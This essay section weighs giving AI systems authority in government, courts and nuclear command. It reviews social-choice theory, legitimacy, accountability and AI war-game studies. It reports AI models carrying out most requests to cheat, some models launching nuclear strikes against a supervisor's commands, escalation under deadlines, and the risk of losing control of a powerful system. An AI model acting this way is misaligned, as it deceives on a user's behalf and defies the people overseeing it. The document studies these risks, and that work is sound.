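With the harm values in the last row, expected harm from the AI system is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, and the ranking reverses. The two options are equal when a total failure does as much harm as 5,000 single errors, that is, when each error does five times the harm it would do alone.

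When an AI system makes the same mistake in many places at once, the harm depends on the kind of decision. A thousand wrong parking fines in one day are a nuisance, and a single repair corrects them all. If a thousand hospitals give the same wrong dose, no nearby hospital is giving the right one, so there is no comparison to reveal the mistake and nowhere nearby to send the patients.

The example is too favorable to people in one respect, because it treats their errors as more independent than they are. Judges share their training, their law books and many prejudices. Offices could also use several different AI systems, which would help, but systems trained on much the same text may well get the same cases wrong.

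### Questions without a correct answer

These arguments assume that a decision can be right or wrong. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of designing the best national health care system. AI might predict how many lives each design would save and what it would cost. However intelligent it was, it could not discover how much the healthy ought to pay for the sick, or whether a year of life counts for more at 30 than at 80, because the answers depend on a choice of standard rather than on facts.

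Fearon points out that mathematics also limits what can be achieved by asking everybody and combining the answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each citizen's ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and turn them into one ranking for society. He proved that no such rule can meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, society's ranking must put A above B; society's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two; and no one person's ranking may always prevail.

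For example, one voter ranks hospitals first, then schools, then tax cuts. The second ranks schools first, then tax cuts, then hospitals, and the last ranks tax cuts first, then hospitals, then schools. Two of the three then prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to hospitals. The majority's preferences form a cycle, and a superintelligence that counted the votes would get the same result.

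Fearon also cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, any rule for choosing among three or more options either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards people for lying about their preferences. An AI government that relied on asking citizens what they want therefore could not count on honest answers.

Measuring how strongly people feel, and not just the order of their preferences, gets around Arrow's theorem. But someone must then decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, which again means choosing a distributive standard.

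The problem arises in decisions that look purely technical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk tool can't generally satisfy every definition of fairness. In a hypothetical example, 50 of every 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group as dangerous, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. But it also flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. Equalising those two rates would make at least one of the other measures unequal, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

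Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to AI systems, so it doesn't by itself support human rule. But it does mean that an AI's accuracy can't justify giving it these decisions. When a parliament chooses a standard, the people who lose out can at least campaign to replace the parliament.

### Legitimacy and consent

Even where a political question has a correct answer, knowing it may not give anyone the right to rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". In his account, the argument for it is that some political decisions are better than others, some people are better at telling which, and those people should therefore decide. Estlund rejects the last step because he thinks power over people needs a justification that they can understand and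 reasonably accept, and that superior knowledge alone doesn't provide one.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends the objection to government by algorithm. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without its directions. Citizens would be in a similar position if they knew only that a system picks out likely tax evaders. Danaher thinks they are entitled to examine the factors that led it to pick them.

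One reply is that people already obey experts they don't understand. Few taxpayers, for example, can follow the tax code. Danaher accepts this but regards it as a compromise that algorithms could make worse. Danaher also doesn't want to block algorithms, because that would give up real gains in accuracy and perhaps in fairness. Citizens can now question a language model about a decision in ordinary words for as long as they like, which they couldn't do in 2016. This helps only if the explanation matches what actually produced the decision, which is hard to check.

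If legitimacy depends on acceptance, public opinion matters. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* gives a higher figure for young Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the pollsters asked 1,496 likely voters under 40 about taking power from most lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy, and 41 per cent were in favour and 49 per cent against. The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored the poll.

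The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The survey averaged about 16 people per country, too few to show much about any particular country. According to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026), the organisation also found that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

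Support drops when surveys ask about specific uses. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that only 34 per cent of respondents would let AI assist with hiring, and only 26 per cent with parole, even if a person made the final decision. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to letting it make the decisions.

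Much of the enthusiasm probably comes from contempt for politicians. A poll question that compares AI with elected representatives also leaves out the people who own the AI. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4 per cent of respondents felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. A poll in which 41 per cent say yes would also not amount to consent from everyone else.

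### Someone to answer for the decision

People who lose a case want to know why, and they want someone who can change the result. Interviewed for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin warns that without human control it can be unclear who is responsible. Some officials might welcome that uncertainty. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate a task either to another person or to an algorithm that performed equally well. Those who delegated to the algorithm could escape punishment more easily.

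Danaher summarises a remedy that lawyers have proposed. People would be notified when an algorithm had singled them out, could examine the evidence and the logic at a hearing, and could appeal to an impartial judge. Danaher doubts that this is enough, because most people and courts would depend on technical experts to tell them what the algorithm had done. Robodebt's victims could also appeal, but the scheme still ran for four years.

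Defenders of delegation can answer that human reasons are also hard to inspect, as the trademark judges show. An AI system has the advantage that people can run it again with different facts, which no litigant can do with a judge. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 eight versions of the accident case, 25 times each, to see which facts changed the outcome. A claimant with access to the system could likewise test whether a different postcode would change the answer. This could strengthen the right to contest a decision, but only if the law grants that access and lets someone outside the agency overturn the result. The law would also have to name an official who answers for the system and has the power to switch it off.

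### Bad goals and bad orders

The psychologist Joshua Greene, also in Conn's article, observes that a manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee must not murder anybody. An AI system may pursue the stated goal without following such unstated limits. Bail tools have a mild version of this problem. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers usually train and test the tools on rearrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A tool can therefore get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime.

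People also pursue bad targets, and a developer who notices that an AI system's target differs from the intended goal can correct it in every copy. This reply holds for bail decisions, where researchers found the problem by examining the data. It is less reassuring for a system capable enough to score well on its own measure while harm builds up elsewhere.

Perfect obedience doesn't solve the problem either, because the person giving the orders may be dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they earned the most by reporting a six every time. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and others let a machine report for them. The researchers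 varied how people instructed the machine.

When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, such as reporting a six after rolling a three. It was about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. Vaguer instructions made it easier to cheat without spelling out the cheating. The 15 per cent figure slightly understates honesty, because only the extreme end of the seven-step dial counted as honest and a person one step away counted as a partial cheat.

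The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in plain language for human and machine agents. In the die game, people requested cheating about equally from both. Across that game and a second one about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while AI models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent.

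Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of them. The most effective guardrail was a flat ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's own instructions, but a dishonest user would be unlikely to add one. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old and the sums were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to current systems running a ministry. Even so, the fact that models follow dishonest instructions weakens the claim that AI resists corruption. A bribed minister who wants to rig a tender needs clerks to go along, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. With an obedient AI system, the minister could simply instruct it to rig the tender, even though the system itself can't be bribed.

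### Power and the way back

Fearon remarks that if AI could do anything physics allows, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reply that AI strengthens whoever uses it, including people who want more democracy. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes an American programme that pays contractors to use AI to reject requests for wasteful medical treatment. They note that the same software could approve necessary treatment faster. They would let judges pick their own AI tools but worry about one company's product spreading through all the courts. Using different tools seems sensible, and it would also reduce the risk of many courts making the same error. But one software product often does take over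 a market, and spreading AI more widely would require people in power to share a tool that would help them stay in power.

One argument against giving AI systems authority is that the decision can't always be reversed. Bad human governments end because leaders die, quarrel and lose elections. An AI system doesn't age, and by the time people regret giving it authority, they may have lost the skills or leverage to take it back. Waiting is easier to correct, because a government that withholds authority by mistake this year can grant it next year.

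But delay harms defendants who are waiting in jail, so the strength of this objection depends on the decision. It is fairly weak for bail, since a court can drop a risk tool and hire more judges. It is close to decisive for command of an army, control of elections and the power to change the rules that govern the AI system itself, because whoever holds those powers can prevent the correction.

### Partial answers

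Governments can choose arrangements between giving AI full authority and giving it none. The most cautious is to let AI only advise. This keeps a person responsible, but in Dane County it produced no measurable benefit. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. The two researchers found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, though automation bias may occur in other settings. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), people judged more accurately when they reached their own verdict before they saw mistaken AI advice. This precaution is easy to take, but it gives up most of the speed AI offers.

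Giving AI systems limited and revocable authority keeps more of the benefits than using them only for advice. A welfare agency could let a system approve claims but never refuse them, so that its mistakes would cost the government money but would not leave claimants unable to pay their rent. The authority could lapse every year unless a legislature renewed it, and the agency could keep enough trained staff to work without the system for a month. These protections cost money, and a legislature under pressure may renew the authority without reviewing it. But they directly address the risk that the transfer of power becomes irreversible, which advice alone avoids only as long as people keep checking the advice.

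The third possibility is to give AI systems more authority as they build a proven record, as happens with surgeons and pilots. The difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) raises in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is how to evaluate a system in a field where only people are trusted to decide. The Dane County trial offers a partial solution. Ben-Michael and colleagues chose at random which hearings came with advice, which let them calculate limits on how well the score would have done alone without letting it decide a case.

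Rare disasters are harder to rule out this way. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. In the 1,000-office example, a total failure does as much harm as 10,000 errors, so the shared system matches people only if it fails totally in less than 1 per cent of rounds. Showing that would take about 300 rounds without a total failure. At one round a week, that would take nearly six years, far longer than any current model stays in use.

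## Military and nuclear decisions

Governments cannot test a nuclear launch system on real nuclear attacks the way a court can test a bail algorithm on a few hundred defendants. Armed forces still have stronger reasons than courts to let machines decide, because a late decision in war can do as much harm as a wrong one.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Officers need part of that time to check the warning, reach the president and explain the options. The president may then have only a few minutes to launch the country's land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, warned in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the American procedure could push a president into retaliating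 in haste.

Commanders also receive more data than their staffs can read. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, cites an estimate that American nuclear command and control consists of more than 250 separate systems. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in nuclear command and control.

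Another pressure is the fear that the other side decides faster, which led the invented ministry to drop its approvals. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and they think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Under a 2022 North Korean law, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. That could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or just that officers have standing orders to do so.

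Governments create some of this pressure themselves. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later does not have to fire within minutes, unless it insists on saving its land-based missiles too or fears that AI will help an enemy find the submarines.

### Warning, planning, targeting and launch

AI can do four jobs in military and nuclear decisions. A warning system interprets sensor data and estimates whether an attack is under way. A planning system drafts options and predicts how an opponent will respond. A targeting system selects targets and matches weapons to them. A system with launch authority can order the weapons to fire.

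Most governments that promise human control mean control over the decision to launch, but a machine can determine the outcome before a leader makes that decision. If the warning system reports an attack with 95 per cent confidence and the planning system offers three ways to retaliate, a president with four minutes to choose is free only in a narrow sense. The Modern War Institute cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who has observed that promises to keep humans in the loop often don't make clear whether they cover the assessment of early warnings. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control".

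Some uses are much less worrying, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, where a mistake wastes a technician's time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in this and in planning, provided that people still use their own judgement in critical decisions.

Armed forces have long let some conventional ship and air defences fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew could not react in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Armed forces accept such risks because a ship might otherwise be sunk. This reasoning is much weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a mistaken launch could start the war that the weapons were supposed to deter.

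### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Tensions were high that month. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September, and the leadership feared an American attack.

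Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov's case supports keeping someone in the warning process who knows things that the sensors can't measure, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. But Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. He later said he had been about 50% confident that it was false. He also thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed it on as real, so having a person on duty was not enough by itself. The case also doesn't show that people are generally better than machines at judging alarms, since better software could have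 checked the angle of the sun and waited for radar data.

### The dead hand

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, the best-known system for partly automating retaliation. Western writers call it the "dead hand", and it entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, whose accounts differ in places.

In the usual account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

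On this account, people decided whether to switch Perimeter on and whether to fire the command rockets. The designers considered a version without the bunker crew, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. The Modern War Institute describes Perimeter as semi-automated and reports that Russia has kept it. Outsiders can't confirm whether the current version still needs a crew.

Rendall and colleagues call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. That seems right for the steps leading up to a launch, but if the usual account is correct, people still had to take the last step. The system also relied on simple sensors and fixed rules, so it is little evidence of how an AI system would judge an ambiguous situation.

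Perimeter offers some support to advocates of automation. Leaders who are sure that their forces will retaliate even if the leaders are killed can wait for an explosion instead of acting on a doubtful alarm, so the system may have made a hasty launch less likely. Some American analysts want an AI-enabled dead hand for the United States, partly to make its threats more believable. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a secret system can't deter anyone. Announcing such a system might deter an enemy, but it would also give the enemy a reason to attack or deceive the system's sensors.

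### Language models as leaders in a crisis

There have been few nuclear crises to study, so researchers have used language models to simulate them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. None of the five models significantly reduced tension over the course of a game, even one that began in peace, and escalation sometimes rose by more than half in one turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so rarely. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them far more often than any of the others. All these models are obsolete, but the last result still matters because anyone who can retrain a model can weaken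 its safety training.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 with 12 newer models. Some models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) respond to these results by rerunning the peaceful scenario with a small model and adding fewer than 50 words telling it to think privately about de-escalation first. Average escalation fell by 57 per cent and nuclear strikes stopped. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A similarly short instruction could probably make a model escalate more, and a commander who wants to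 win may well write one.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

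In nearly every game, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only 25 per cent of the time. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to simulate the confusion of war.

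GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games against the other two models, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. When the scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simpler game, where 65 per cent of ordinary games ended in war, but all 80 did when the models knew that play would stop after ten rounds. When the models could communicate, only 42.5 per cent of games ended in war. A model that looks restrained in testing may therefore behave differently when time is running out, as it would be in a real nuclear alert.

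Payne's rules partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so a model that escalated was to some extent playing well. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy instead of a game, with real countries in the leading role. On the crisis questions, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

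The gap between these results and Payne's is smaller than it looks, because a rate of nuclear use that seems low for a single piece of advice can be high over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include nuclear use at least once.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these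 differences may reflect real strategy.

The language of a prompt can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch, yet four models launched in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of nuclear bombing, which is plausible but hard to test without the training data.

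These studies measure different things, so their rates can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use | People who played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | About 0.2 per cent of actions or less with safety training, about 7 per cent without | None |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | At least one tactical use in 95 per cent of games | None |
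| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers on four topics | Under 2 per cent of crisis answers | None |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per condition | 0 to 100 per cent, depending on model, language and situation | None |

The earlier *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a game about a crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. The models chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The models and experts differed more in how they reacted to events. After a restrained first move, 65 per cent of human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of simulated teams. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant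 difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in the later studies.

### What a game leaves out

A model may treat a simulated crisis as a strategy puzzle or a piece of fiction, both of which are common in its training text. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates are therefore hard to interpret as a willingness to kill.

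Human war games have the same weakness, because players who order a strike face no real consequences. It would therefore be unfair to compare the models with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were frightened. Payne suggests that fear may help sustain the taboo against nuclear use, and that models may lack that fear. But he also says the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because the world has seen few severe nuclear crises and has survived all of them.

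A real adviser would also have options that the tests left out, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. And a ministry would probably customise its model with instructions and documents, and have staff work with it. So the experiments can't predict how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. They are better at exposing specific faults, such as advice that changes when someone repeats the question. A ministry should test its own system for these faults.

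### Could AI make a crisis calmer?

People under stress misread good information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Several of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing. An AI system that repeatedly warned the crew of their mistake might have saved the people on the airliner. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to build advanced AI, accept that it might reduce conflict caused by misperception and help monitor arms control agreements.

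An example with invented figures shows how much a more accurate warning system could help. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that to about 9 per cent. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91 per cent of the time.

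An alarm's meaning therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a judgement about the other side's leaders. Petrov made such a judgement when he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. AI can learn to recognise sunlight on clouds from years of satellite images, but it has no examples of a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Rendall and colleagues note that Payne argued in 2018 that software expecting rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

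The hopeful view also depends on how governments use the system. An enemy will try to feed it false data, so it needs independent sensors that are hard to fool at the same time. If AI cuts the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to one, leaders gain nine minutes to think only if they keep the same deadline. The Modern War Institute recommends human overrides and policies that give leaders more time to decide, but a state that fears a faster rival will find such policies hard to keep.

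### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention warning systems or conventional weapons, and it provides no way to check compliance.

Stated American policy goes further. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the commitment in similar words. "Informing" could cover early warning, but the text does not specify the human's role in it.

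Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 says that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, not a ban with penalties. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous systems required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve each shot.

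Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control in some form, though the wording varies considerably. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. Russia told other governments in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not define them. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

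Some written commitments cover more than the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. A Chinese white paper of November 2025, quoted by the Arms Control Association, says that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. That wording could include conventional weapons, but it does not specify which systems are relevant or what the people in control must be able to do.

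## The first-mover argument, premise by premise

A country loses little by promising to keep people in control of weapons if a few months' delay does no lasting harm. The promise looks reckless if, as Aschenbrenner argues, the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. That prediction depends on six premises: AI speeds up AI research, the leader advances faster than its rivals can copy its work, greater capability turns into power, the rivals cannot stop the leader in time, the leader chooses to use its power, and the AI system obeys the leader.

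Few critics reject all six premises. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes only how fast machines would improve themselves. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept rapid progress for the sake of argument but doubt many of its supposed consequences.

| Premise | A reason to doubt it | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research without stalling | Good ideas become harder to find | Thorstad |
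| The leader gains faster than rivals copy | Rivals can steal or imitate its models | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
| Capability turns into power | New technologies usually spread, and modest advantages don't change the world order | Christiano |
| Rivals cannot stop the leader in time | They can sabotage its project or threaten nuclear retaliation | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Pimpale |
| The leader chooses to use its power | A government may lack the political will | Pimpale |
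| The system obeys the leader | People may lose control of it | Rendall and colleagues |

All six premises must hold for the first developer to end up ruling everyone else. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all six would hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and such calculations are easy to abuse, because almost any forecast looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps. The premises also affect one another. Very fast research would leave rivals less time to copy or interfere, but it would also leave the leader less time to make sure the system obeys. A country might also build a large lead without self-improving AI, for instance by owning most of the world's advanced chips.

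### AI in AI research

AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the effect at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

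Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a small piece of evidence for the next premise, since it shows a leading company keeping its research ideas from competitors.

A doubled pace is still far from an intelligence explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that gains over a few generations of systems do not imply that the acceleration will last. AI also helps with some parts of research more than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to investigate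 is a large part of research, and developers can't easily train a model to do it when nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion assume implausible growth. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad describes it, machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double, but just before month 18 it passes a thousand times its starting level and approaches infinity. Curves of this shape have misled people before. A famous 1960 paper fitted one to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

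Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because research is like fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added more money and people while its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Bostrom had assumed that improving AI would get easier as systems grew more powerful. Thorstad replies, according to a reader's *Summary* of the paper, that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence.

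Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, approaches the question through mathematics. The usual model takes some measure of capability, *A*, and makes its rate of growth depend on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^r

If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Some economists derive *r* from two effects. The first is that researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much of the benefit survives. The second is that ideas get harder to find, and β measures how quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* is their efficiency in using those chips, then r = 1 + λ − β.

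In this equation, β represents Thorstad's fishing problem, which slows growth but does not by itself rule out runaway growth. With λ at 0.8, for example, growth is faster than exponential if β is 0.5 (*r* = 1.3) and slower than exponential if β is 1 (*r* = 0.8). Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero in many fields, but the dispute is about whether it is larger than λ in this one.

Ord adds the question of how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

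Ord proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, there are only finitely many generations before any given date, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Ord thinks there is very likely such a minimum, because training a model takes time and building better chip factories takes years.

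Ord does not conclude that self-improving AI is safe. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while the generation time fell, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off only later. Even a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress each year. He also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

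The first-mover argument depends on how much the leader gains before its rivals catch up, and doesn't require infinite growth. If the leader is seven months ahead and each generation takes at least a month, it can complete at most seven generations in that time. Seven doublings would multiply its capability by 2⁷ = 128, while seven gains of 10 per cent would less than double it. Thorstad's objection therefore still has force, because it concerns the size of each step.

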